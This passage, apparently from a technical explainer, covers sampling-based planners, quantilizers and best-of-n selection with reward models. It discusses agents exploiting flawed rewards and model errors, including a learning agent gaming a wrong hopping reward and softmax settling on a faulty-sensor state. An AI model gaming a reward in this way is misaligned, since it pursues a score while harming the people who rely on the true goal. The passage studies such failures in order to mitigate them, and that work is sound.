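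$$6+\frac{3^2}{3^2+\text{spread}^2}\,(\hat R-6).$$

This gives 9.6 for plan X and 8.2 for plan Y, so X is better. The correction lowers X's prediction by 0.4 of its spread and Y's by almost one full spread. If true returns had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 3, the estimates would be 10.0 and 11.2, and Y would be better, because high returns would be less rare and a high prediction would deserve more trust.

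In MPPI, a penalty also changes how far apart the scores are, and so how sharply the planner selects.

### Penalties in practice

In *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction*, Tian, Finn and Wu (2023) tested a penalty for uncertain predictions using a simulated robot arm at a desk. An MPPI planner scored each plan with one of four video-prediction models, chosen at random, and subtracted a penalty based on the largest deviation from the average prediction. They tried three temperatures, with and without the penalty, and reported the best result for each task. The penalty slightly improved success at pushing an upright block off the table, made little difference to pressing a button, and slightly reduced success at opening a slide. Each setting had only two runs, so these small differences are weak evidence either way. Running four models instead of one quadrupled the computation.

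The worst-model rule had mixed results in simulated driving. *UMBRELLA* (Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues, 2021) planned with an ensemble of models that predict several ways other drivers might react. The standard planner averaged all its simulated plans using MPPI's weights. The pessimistic version averaged only the plans from the model whose plans had the lowest total return.

| Test | Standard planner: success | Pessimistic planner: success |
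|---|---|---|
| Motorway, recorded traffic | 60% | 53% |
| Left turn, familiar starting positions | 63% | 50% |
| Left turn, new starting positions | 43% | 53% |

Pessimism reduced success in familiar situations and increased it in unfamiliar ones, which is consistent with the argument for it. But each left-turn test had only 30 scenarios, and the differences of four and three scenarios could be due to chance. On the motorway, the pessimistic planner rarely changed lanes and got trapped more often, and cars behind then ran into it. The test made these collisions more likely because the other cars replayed recorded routes and did not brake.

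Representing noise in the world had a larger effect. An otherwise identical planner with a deterministic model, which in effect averages over the other drivers' possible reactions, succeeded in only 27% of the familiar left turns and 20% of the new ones. The experiment also showed that the reward function described good driving poorly, an error that no ensemble of models can detect. On the motorway, every version of the planner earned a higher average reward than the human drivers, who never crashed.

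More recent planners often look only a few steps ahead and use a *value function*, a learned estimate of the return after that. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) found in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that value functions can be the main source of overrated plans. Adding MPPI search to a method called MR.Q lowered its performance, even though its model was about as accurate as that of a similar method that benefits from search. MR.Q trains its value function on its policy's actions, but the search chose other actions, whose values the function overestimated. Taking the minimum over an ensemble of value functions corrected this, and the resulting planner outperformed leading methods overall across more than 50 tasks.

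In *Efficient TDMPC*, Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) tested averaging and penalties separately. Their planner, also based on MPPI, combines four dynamics networks with two value networks and averages the eight resulting estimates. To measure exploitation, they planned from 512 stored states on each of four tasks, once with a single pair of networks and once with the average. They then ran the planned actions in the simulator, still using the learned value networks to estimate the return after the last action.

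Plans optimized for a single pair of networks got very high scores from that pair. They scored much lower in the simulator, often lower than the action a trained policy would have taken. Plans optimized for the average had a smaller predicted advantage over the policy, but that prediction agreed better with the simulator. Averaging also sped up learning. Adding two, four and eight dynamics networks to an earlier planner raised the area under its learning curve by 10%, 22% and 33%, respectively.

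Evers and colleagues penalize uncertain predictions when the planner computes new plans for stored states. These plans serve only as training examples for the policy. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, but not on the others. On one walking task, a weight of 10 worked better than 1, 3 or 30. The weight multiplies the standard error of the average of eight estimates, so a weight of 10 corresponds to about 3.5 times their standard deviation. Also applying the penalty to the plans that the robot executed did not further improve performance on four humanoid tasks. This is likely because executing a plan produces new data that can correct the models, while plans used only as training examples produce none.

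### Planning without a penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case against pessimism. It begins with a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. Predictions from an ensemble trained on these data vary about ten times as much for the other machine, so with a large enough penalty, the agent never tries it.

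An agent without a penalty can try the unknown machine before deciding which one to keep playing. Suppose it has 100 plays, and ten are enough to tell which machine is better. On average, the agent wins 47 times if the unknown machine pays out 20% of the time, and 80 times if that machine pays out 80% of the time. The pessimistic agent averages 50 wins in either case.

To apply this idea to robots, Ni and colleagues trained a policy with a memory inside an ensemble of 100 models, using a single model for each simulated run. The memory lets the policy work out from experience which models are accurate and adapt to them. This method trains a policy instead of searching at every step, but the scoring problem is the same. It ends a simulated run when disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the training data, rather than penalizing disagreement. This often allows runs of several hundred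 steps.

Long runs reduce overestimation because they rely less on the value function. The estimated return after *H* steps is the sum of the predicted rewards plus γ^*H* times the value function's estimate, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.13 after 200. Ending runs at a lower level of disagreement reduced the average score on the main set of robot tasks from 80 to 23 and made the value estimates far too high.

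They also added a penalty to their method, in proportion to disagreement. The average scores were as follows:

| Tasks | No penalty | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Ant in a maze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

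The comparison is biased towards having no penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without one. They also tuned them by performance in the true environment, which would be impossible for someone who has only recordings. The averages hide large differences. On one dataset for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106.

The method without a penalty set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but the best pessimistic method had a higher average on all four groups of tasks (for example, 83.6 against 80.1 on D4RL locomotion). The method without a penalty did best with recordings of poor behaviour, where better actions are likely to be missing from the data. It was among the best methods on only 3 of the 15 datasets that recorded fairly good behaviour in a narrow range of situations.

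### Letting the planner make mistakes

Penalizing uncertainty can keep a planner from collecting the data that would reduce it. If the planner never executes plan Y because the models disagree about it, it collects no data on plan Y. The models then continue to disagree, and whether the true return is 6 or 18 remains unknown.

A planner that keeps learning can test plan Y by executing it. PETS adds the data from each trial to its training set and retrains its networks before the next trial. If the cart's wheels spin at a push of 2, the data show that the cart did not move, and the retrained networks can learn to predict this. When the search exploits an error in the model, executing the plan therefore collects data that can help correct it. On four simulated tasks, PETS matched the final performance of PPO, a standard method that learns without a model, in fewer than 100 trials. Most of its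 advantage over a single deterministic network came from the probabilistic ensemble. More elaborate ways of carrying uncertainty through the simulation added little.

Abraham, Handa and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control*, correct the ensemble while the robot is acting. Their models are physics simulators with different values for unknown quantities, such as the mass of an object or the position of a door hinge. MPPI runs candidates in all of them and multiplies each candidate's usual weight by the probability that its simulator is right. Observations update these probabilities during the task. The method does not penalize disagreement between simulators, but the robot's actions are still cautious at first and become bolder as the simulators improve. In one simulated task, a robot did a backflip even though the masses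 of its body parts were unknown, using 20 simulators with four candidates each.

This kind of correction works only if the robot can survive its mistakes and the model is updated soon enough to prevent it from repeating them. A planner that works from a fixed set of recordings gets no corrections, and if a crash is what reveals an error in a car's model, the correction comes too late. Pessimism helps most in these cases, provided the recordings contain a plan good enough to fall back on.

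## Comparison with quantilizers

An uncertainty penalty protects a planner only from errors that it can detect. A *quantilizer* also gives some protection from errors nobody has noticed, because it picks at random from the best few per cent of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the best action it can find. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. A sampling-based planner needs only small changes to become nearly a quantilizer, but the usual versions of MPPI and CEM lack a quantilizer's guarantee.

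### Taylor's guarantee

Let *p* be the base distribution over actions, where an action can be a whole plan, and let *U* be the estimated utility of each action. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by *U*, keeps the top actions that together have probability *q* under *p*, and draws one of them with probability proportional to *p*. In this section *q* is a number between 0 and 1, no longer a distribution. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer samples from *p*, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer of *U*.

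*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible outputs of a language model, which could just as well be plans:

| Plan | Base probability | Estimated utility | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.64 | 0.4 |

A maximizer always picks plan 3, the worst one. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top tenth, which consists of plan 3's 2% and another 8% from plan 1, so it picks plan 3 a fifth of the time and plan 1 otherwise. Its picks have an average true quality of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a random draw from the base distribution and 0.40 for the maximizer.

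Now suppose that *U* leaves out some cost *C*, which is unknown but never negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of the actions it keeps by 1/*q* (or less, for an action on the border) and never chooses the others. If *Q* is the resulting distribution, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q* for every action *a*, and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C]=\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,C(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[C]}{q}.$$

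The expected hidden cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. If *C* is 1 for disastrous actions and 0 for all others, the same inequality limits the probability of a disaster. In the example, the probability of plan 3 rises from 2% to 20%, the largest increase the bound allows.

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more estimated utility with the same guarantee. If a rule makes some action *t* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the expected cost could rise by the full factor *t*, because the whole hidden cost might lie on that action. So a rule that guarantees a factor of 1/*q* has to keep every density ratio at or below 1/*q*. Quantilization gets the most estimated utility under this cap by giving the top action as much probability as allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

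The proof fails if hidden effects can also be good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to the case where the base distribution's hidden benefits and costs cancel on average and no hidden benefit exceeds 1. The guarantee is much weaker in this case. A 0.1-quantilizer may have an expected hidden cost of up to 9, because it might exclude every action with a hidden benefit. If hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only copying the base distribution has any guarantee. If costs have a known limit but benefits do not, either copying or maximizing has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

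### Why the base distribution has to be trustworthy

The guaranteed bound is a multiple of the base distribution's hidden cost, so it is useful only if that cost is small. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to take them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. They also worry that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance until it suddenly fails. The three plans show how this could happen. As *q* falls, the average estimated utility rises steadily, but the true quality drops from 0.88 at *q* = 0.5 to 0.80 at *q* = 0.1 and 0.40 at *q* = 0.02.

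According to *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, quantilizing is the right response when the agent knows only that the average size of the errors in *U* is small under the base distribution. The agent then has to assume the worst about actions that are rare under the base distribution, and it should spread its choice over many actions in case the errors are concentrated on a few. An agent that knew the errors were small for every action could simply maximize *U*. The essay leaves open what kind of uncertainty would justify exponential weights like those of MPPI.

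### Density ratios of common selection rules

A planner has a quantilizer's guarantee if there is a limit on how many times likelier it can make any plan than the plan was under the proposal distribution, which serves as the base distribution.

| Selection rule | Largest density ratio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q*-quantilizer | 1/*q* | 10 for *q* = 0.1 |
| Best-of-*n* | *n* | 300 for 300 candidates |
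| Random pick from the *k* best of *N* | *N*/*k* | 10 for 30 of 300 |
| Draw from MPPI's target distribution | exp((mean cost − minimum cost)/λ) | 3,000 for a gap of 8λ |
| Draw from a batch of *N* using MPPI's weights | *N* | 1,200 for 1,200 candidates |

Best-of-*n* makes the very best plans up to *n* times as likely as they are under the sampling distribution, so best-of-300 has the same worst case as a 1/300-quantilizer. The quantilizer's expected score is somewhat higher, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers implies. For Gaussian scores, it is 3.02 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.88 for best-of-300.

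The bound for elites follows from counting. Let *A* be any set of plans, such as the disastrous ones. A batch of *N* plans contains *N* *p*(*A*) plans from *A* on average, so the elites contain at most that many on average. The planner executes each elite with probability 1/*k*, so it executes a plan from *A* with probability at most (*N*/*k*) *p*(*A*).

Picking a random elite from the best 30 of 300 has the same limit on risk as best-of-10 but a higher average score, 1.75 standard deviations instead of 1.54. A true 0.1-quantilizer would reach 1.755. A planner that keeps the elite fraction fixed can therefore use extra simulations to improve its score without raising the limit.

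MPPI's target distribution multiplies the proposal by exp(−*S*/λ), divided by the average of this quantity. The ratio is largest for the cheapest plan. By Jensen's inequality, the average is at least exp(−mean cost/λ), so

$$\frac{q^*}{p}\;\le\;\frac{e^{-S_{\min}/\lambda}}{e^{-\mathbb{E}_p[S]/\lambda}}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[S]-S_{\min}}{\lambda}\right).$$

The race car had λ = 12.5, so if the average plan's cost is 100 above the lowest, the bound is e⁸, or about 3,000. Penalties for leaving the track can make this gap far larger. If costs have no minimum, as with a linear cost and Gaussian noise, there is no bound. A planner that executes one candidate from a batch of *N*, drawn according to MPPI's weights, still has a bound of *N*, because no candidate can have a weight above 1.

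The weights are exponential because the objective penalizes KL divergence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) compares this penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio instead of its logarithm. With the chi-squared penalty, the weights rise linearly above a threshold. If rewards range over ten times the penalty's strength, the density ratio can reach about 22,000 with the KL penalty but only about ten with the chi-squared penalty.

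For the same reason, a limit on KL divergence is a poor substitute for a limit on the density ratio. Best-of-300 has a divergence of 4.7 nats from its proposal and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 0.03%. Another rule with the same divergence could raise it to 39%. The trust regions of Walker and colleagues limit only the divergence, so they do not exclude such an increase.

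### Exponential weights and faulty rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) compares quantilization with *softmax*, which, like MPPI, uses exponential weights. In the paper's example, one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1. All the other actions lead to a state where a faulty sensor reports a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0. With many actions, softmax nearly always ends up in the faulty state, while the paper's quantilizer ends up in each state half the time.

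Most of this difference comes from the base distribution. Their quantilizer samples states, whereas softmax samples actions, so a quantilizer that sampled the same actions would also nearly always choose the faulty state. Likewise, quantilizing random plans from a planner's proposal distribution doesn't help if most of the high-scoring ones score well because of the same flaw in the model.

They also tested both methods on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which was faulty in the same way. Their quantilizer explored the grid, picked a random tile from those with a reported reward above a threshold, and stayed there. With four good tiles, each worth 0.9, it earned an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. Softmax earned 0.11, and Q-learning, a standard method that maximizes reward, earned 0.01. With one good tile, the quantilizer earned only 0.05 to 0.38, since random choice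 works best when good options far outnumber faulty ones.

### How planners lose the guarantee

The bounds in the table apply to planners that execute one of their candidates. MPPI executes an average of its candidates, which can be a plan that the proposal rarely produces and that no sensible candidate resembles. Suppose the pillar from the earlier example is so narrow that only 4% of random steering values hit it. With 300 candidates and a very high temperature, the average of the candidates that miss the pillar will hit it about 60% of the time. That is 15 times the collision rate of a single random candidate, even though the planner gave no weight to any candidate that collides.

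More samples make this worse because the average then varies less between searches. With infinitely many samples, the planner always returns the same plan. Carey points out that when actions are continuous, the base distribution gives any single action zero probability. A rule that always picks one fixed action therefore has no limit on its hidden cost, even if it picks that action by weighing utility against similarity to demonstrations.

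Refitting the proposal can also make some plans far likelier than they were under the first proposal. In the one-number example, where CEM keeps the best tenth, the factor reaches 15 after one round, about 690 after three, and about 3 × 10¹³ after 30. If refitting widens the Gaussian in any direction, the factor has no upper limit. A planner could execute a random elite from the last round, which would make any plan at most ten times likelier than under that round's proposal, but the earlier rounds have already moved that proposal. A warm start from the previous plan also moves the proposal.

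*The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin et al., 2013) concerns a different kind of quantile from the one in quantilizers, so its title does not mean that CEM is a quantilizer. When scores are noisy, CEM favours plans that sometimes score very well over plans with a high average. Suppose half the candidates always score 10, while the other half score 30 a fifth of the time and otherwise 0. The best tenth then consists entirely of plans of the second kind that happened to score 30, although such plans average only 6. CEM therefore seeks risk, whereas a quantilizer limits it. Goschin et al. propose a variant that optimizes the average.

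Even a planner that executes a random elite from its first batch has a guarantee only relative to its proposal, which is usually Gaussian noise. There is no reason to think that random motor commands are safe on average. They are also mostly useless, so the planner needs a very small *q*. In the earlier example, where one random ten-push plan in ten billion was good, a quantilizer would need *q* = 10⁻¹⁰ to choose good plans reliably, and could then raise the hidden cost by a factor of ten billion.

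### Proposals cloned from demonstrations

If human operators succeed at a task half the time, a quantilizer over accurate copies of their behaviour can choose successful plans with *q* = 0.5, and the hidden cost can at most double. Such a planner would train a model to imitate the demonstrations, draw a few hundred plans from it, score them in the world model and execute one of the best at random. It would not average plans or refit the proposal. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at a form of quantilization for planning with a learned model in 2017, though with little analysis of why it works.

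Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward. The other two were driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball. Each task had between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people doing it. The quantilizers imitated only the recordings with the highest reward, while an ordinary learning agent maximized the reward directly.

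That agent exploited the wrong reward on all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers by the true measure. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation of all the recordings at driving and pinball. Only the quantilizer that used the best 1% of recordings improved substantially on imitation, and only on the hopping robot. The theory did not predict this pattern, since the guarantee applied only to pinball, the one task where hidden effects could not be positive.

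Choosing among recorded demonstrations doesn't make the score more accurate. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that success fell when the model chose among 30 demonstrations instead of five. A density-ratio limit does not prevent this. If more than half of the demonstrations fail on the new task, as they did there, a planner limited to doubling each demonstration's base probability can still fail every time.

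Cloning also introduces errors. If the clone makes some plan five times as likely as the demonstrators do, a 0.1-quantilizer can make it 50 times as likely as they do. A clone that adds Gaussian noise to the demonstrated actions can produce plans that no demonstrator would ever carry out, and the demonstrators' probabilities place no limit on how likely the quantilizer is to choose those plans.

### Forty searches a second

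A controller searches many times, and the risks add up. Suppose one plan in a million from the proposal is disastrous, and the controller searches 40 times a second, as the race car did. In an hour it makes 144,000 searches. The probability of at least one disaster is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual searches:

| Rule at each search | Limit per search | Sum over one hour |
|---|---|---|
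| Random draw from the proposal | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 |
| Random pick from the best 30 of 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 |
| Best-of-300 | 3 in 10,000 | 43 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the last two sums give no information. For best-of-300, the sum passes 1 after 83 seconds. The limit assumes the model rates every disastrous plan above all others, so a sum above 1 does not mean a disaster is likely. If the model gives disastrous plans average scores, selection hardly changes their probability. But guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% per hour with best-of-300 would require a proposal that produces a disastrous plan less than once in four billion draws. This would have to hold for every new proposal, including those centred on the previous plan.

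### Quantilizing whole policies

Another problem with quantilizing every step is that fairly common steps can add up to a very unlikely sequence. Suppose a human driver steers slightly left in 10% of all steps, independently of the steps before, and ten such steps in a row take the car off the road. The driver does this once in ten billion ten-step sequences. If the estimated utility is always highest for steering left, a planner that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to every step will steer left ten times in a row with certainty. Each left step becomes only ten times likelier, but over ten steps this makes the sequence ten billion times likelier.

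Quantilizing the whole sequence avoids this. A 0.1-quantilizer over ten-step sequences would leave the road at most once in a billion sequences. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* points out that an agent can still choose its actions one at a time, by drawing each conditional on the earlier ones so that the complete sequence has the quantilizer's distribution. For a planner, this amounts to picking one elite sequence and executing all of it.

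The same reasoning applies to an hour of control if the designer quantilizes *policies*, which are complete rules for choosing actions from observations, by drawing one policy at the start and using it throughout. If the base policies cause a disaster in one hour out of a thousand, a 0.1-quantilizer does so in at most one hour out of a hundred, however many actions it takes. Carey treats multi-step tasks this way, with whole policies as the actions.

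This safety comes with much weaker selection. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, each with a Gaussian score of standard deviation 1, and the total score is their sum. Quantilizing every step with *q* = 0.1 raises the total by about 175, but the density ratio can reach 10¹⁰⁰. Quantilizing whole runs keeps the density ratio to at most ten, but raises the total by only about 17.5, because the total score of a random run has a standard deviation of 10. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, where this trade-off arises. Ranking policies also requires the model to predict a whole hour, and errors in learned models accumulate over much shorter periods.

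Everitt and colleagues add that sampling from high-scoring policies may not provide any variety. If the observed reward is very high in a single faulty state and many routes lead there, most of the best policies may be different ways of reaching that state. They propose choosing among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, but they consider this too demanding to use in practice.

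A compromise between comparing individual steps and comparing whole policies is to compare how often two policies visit each combination of state and action. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates the ratio of these frequencies with a network trained to tell the two policies' data apart. If a policy visits every combination at most ten times as often as a trusted policy does, any hidden cost that adds up over visits is at most ten times the trusted policy's, however long the task. This limit does not cover costs that depend on a sequence, such as steering left ten times in a row, unless the state records what happened before.

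### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with few bits?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is no safer than a maximizer that can output only log₂(1/*q*) bits. If *q* = 1/1,024 and plans drawn at random from the base distribution are put in a long list, a plan from the top *q* fraction will probably turn up within the first few thousand entries. Giving its position on the list takes 10 bits plus a small constant, so a maximizer that can output only that many bits does about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a program that takes 10 bits to write down makes up about a thousandth of it, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller *q* will do at least as well as that program. The critics conclude that if restricting a powerful AI system to a short output would not make it safe, quantilizing won't either.

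The equivalence is roughly right and matches the earlier result that best-of-*n* applies at most log₂ *n* bits of selection. But how much harm a few bits can do depends on the base distribution. A 1/4-quantilizer over a human operator's attempts uses two bits to pick one of about four things the operator might have done anyway, whereas with random programs, a short string of bits can specify something no person would do. The objection is therefore strongest against base distributions that nobody has reason to trust. A planner that searches Gaussian noise for a one-in-ten-billion plan applies about 33 bits of selection, which is enough to single out an equally rare plan that exploits an error in the model.

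## Best-of-n answers from language models

Best-of-*n* is also a common way to get better answers from a language model. The candidates are answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* scores them. The reward model is usually another language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

### The same search with different parts

Each part of random shooting has a counterpart:

| Random shooting | Best-of-*n* answers |
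|---|---|
| Current state | Prompt |
| Proposal distribution | Language model |
| Candidate plan | Sampled answer |
| Action | Token (a word or part of a word) |
| Model that predicts the next state | Adding the token to the text |
| Cost | Reward model's score, with the sign reversed |

In best-of-*n* sampling, the counterpart of a planner's dynamics model makes no prediction errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes text generation as a process in which each token leads to exactly one next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. The reward model therefore scores the actual answer, whereas a robot's planner scores a prediction. On the Metaworld robot tasks, the cost function worked well on the states the robot reached but failed on the predicted ones. Best-of-*n* cannot fail in this way, but the reward model can still misjudge the text.

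A language model is also a far better proposal distribution than Gaussian noise. If it solves a problem one time in ten, a batch of 30 answers will include a correct one 96% of the time, whereas the earlier search for a good ten-push plan needed billions of draws. A model trained on human writing is closer to the trusted distribution that a quantilizer needs, though its answers can still be wrong or harmful.

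A single answer has no feedback loop. The user gets whatever answer the reward model preferred, and the process ends.

### When selection becomes control

In the terms of *Selection vs Control*, choosing one complete answer is pure selection, since the rejected answers cost only computing time.

A system can also select block by block, drawing several continuations of the text, keeping one and continuing from there. Aminian and colleagues mention a version of this by Mudgal and others. Selecting by block can apply far more selection for the same amount of generated text. For an answer of ten blocks, choosing the best of four complete answers gives a KL divergence of 0.9 bits. Choosing the best of four candidates for every block produces the same number of tokens but gives up to 9.2 bits, because the divergences of the blocks add up. To use the extra selection well, the scorer has to estimate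 from an unfinished answer how good the finished one will be, so prediction errors again affect the choice.

Selecting text block by block resembles receding-horizon control, except that no external environment responds to each block. The next state is just the text chosen so far, so the system learns nothing new by observing it. Selection becomes control in the full sense when the system acts on something outside itself and observes the result before choosing again.

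Several recent robot controllers apply best-of-n selection to a *vision-language-action model*, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. In *DiVeR* (2026), the model generates *N* short sequences of actions at each decision step. A learned verifier scores them, the robot executes the best, and the next decision starts from a new image. *VeriSpace* (2026) selects single commands of seven numbers, six for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. Its verifier scores each command on whether it makes geometric sense and brings the robot closer to the goal.

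*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that sampling more candidate actions helps a robot only if its verifier can identify the best one. The paper's method trains the verifier on the outcomes of the robot's earlier attempts and leaves the action model unchanged.

The candidates also need to differ. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) compares four ways to produce them: sampling the action model repeatedly, fitting a Gaussian to a few of its actions and sampling from that, rephrasing the instruction, and drawing several actions for each rephrasing. The Gaussian resembles CEM's proposal, but it is fitted without first selecting the best actions.

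These verifiers score an action directly, without simulating its outcome. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, also describes systems that predict outcomes. One of them, FOREWARN, uses a world model to predict the outcome of each candidate and a vision-language model to judge the predictions. FOREWARN therefore has every part of a sampling-based planner, including a model whose errors it can exploit. The survey also describes KnowNo, which asks a person for help when several actions remain plausible.

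### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known early measurements of what happens as *n* grows, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and selected answers with the smaller models. The language models were from the GPT-3 series.

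As *n* grew, the predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. They call this *overoptimization*, and it is the counterpart of model exploitation in a planner. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still held.

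The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Past the peak, the gain therefore declines slowly as *n* grows. If the peak came at *n* = 100, the gain would disappear at about 5 million answers, according to the formula.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms to different errors. Random errors in the score reduce α, as in the optimizer's curse, but cannot make the true reward fall if they are independent of quality and either Gaussian or bounded. The researchers suspect that the fall comes from answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond the point where length helps.

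Larger reward models and more training data both improved the results. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning against the same reward models needed much more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize. Training can change the text in ways unrelated to the reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods.

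A newer study explains how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. If people have compared *M* pairs of answers, and a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, no selection rule with KL divergence *D* can gain more than

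$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

on average. Selection beyond ln(1+2*pM*) nats cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information to guide it. For best-of-*n*, this means that *n* should grow with the number of relevant comparisons, and at most roughly in proportion to it. More data raises the limit slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

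They tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest true reward grew approximately like √(ln *M*), even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but they are less decisive between √(ln *M*) and ln *M*, which fitted the smallest model's results almost equally well.

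### Why large batches need a different rule

Best-of-*n* uses one number for two purposes. A larger *n* makes it more likely that the batch contains a good answer, but also more likely that it contains an overrated one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* derives a limit on the resulting loss, compared with a policy that gives good answers. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's answers. Let *C* be the *coverage coefficient*, the average density ratio of the good policy to the language model, over the good policy's answers. If the good policy picks at random from the correct answers, and the language model produces correct answers 10% of the time, *C* is 10. For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough *n*, the expected loss is at most a constant times

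$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the risk of missing good answers. The second term arises because the density ratio is at most *n*, so the average squared error can grow by at most a factor of *n*.

Two reward models with the same ε² = 0.0001 show how the second term arises. One overrates one answer in a hundred by 0.1, and the other overrates one in ten thousand by 1. Suppose all the other answers are equally good and the overrated ones score just above them. Best-of-100 with the first model then picks an overrated answer 63% of the time, losing 0.06 on average. Best-of-10,000 with the second model picks one equally often, but loses 0.63 on average. This difference can't be predicted from the average error on ordinary answers.

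Even with the best choice of *n*, best-of-*n* can lose more than necessary. Leaving out constants, for *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01 it guarantees a loss of at most about 0.17, while the lowest loss any method can guarantee is √(*C*ε²), or about 0.03. The gap nearly closes when the good policy's density ratio is about the same for all its answers, as it is when answers are simply right or wrong.

The paper's alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, separates the number of answers from the strength of selection. Instead of taking the top answer, it approximates the distribution that maximizes predicted reward minus λ times the chi-squared divergence, the penalty described in the comparison with quantilizers. If *r̂* is an answer's predicted reward, its weight is

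$$w=\max\{0,\,(\hat r-c)/\lambda\}.$$

The algorithm draws a batch of answers and chooses the threshold *c* so that their weights average 1. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This step is called *rejection sampling*.

Suppose five answers have predicted rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. The table gives the probability of choosing each one, with λ = 0.2 for the last two rules:

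| Rule | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Exponential weights | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 83% |
| Inference-time pessimism | 0 | 0 | 7% | 27% | 67% |

The threshold here is 0.33, so the two worst answers get no weight. With rewards between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/λ, which is 6 in this case. Drawing more answers brings the result closer to the intended distribution but does not make the selection stronger.

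With the right λ and enough answers, the method has a guaranteed loss within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and the guarantee still holds as *n* grows. In general, exponential weights cannot achieve this at any temperature. However, the right λ depends on *C* and ε, which are usually unknown, and the true reward can still fall as *n* grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

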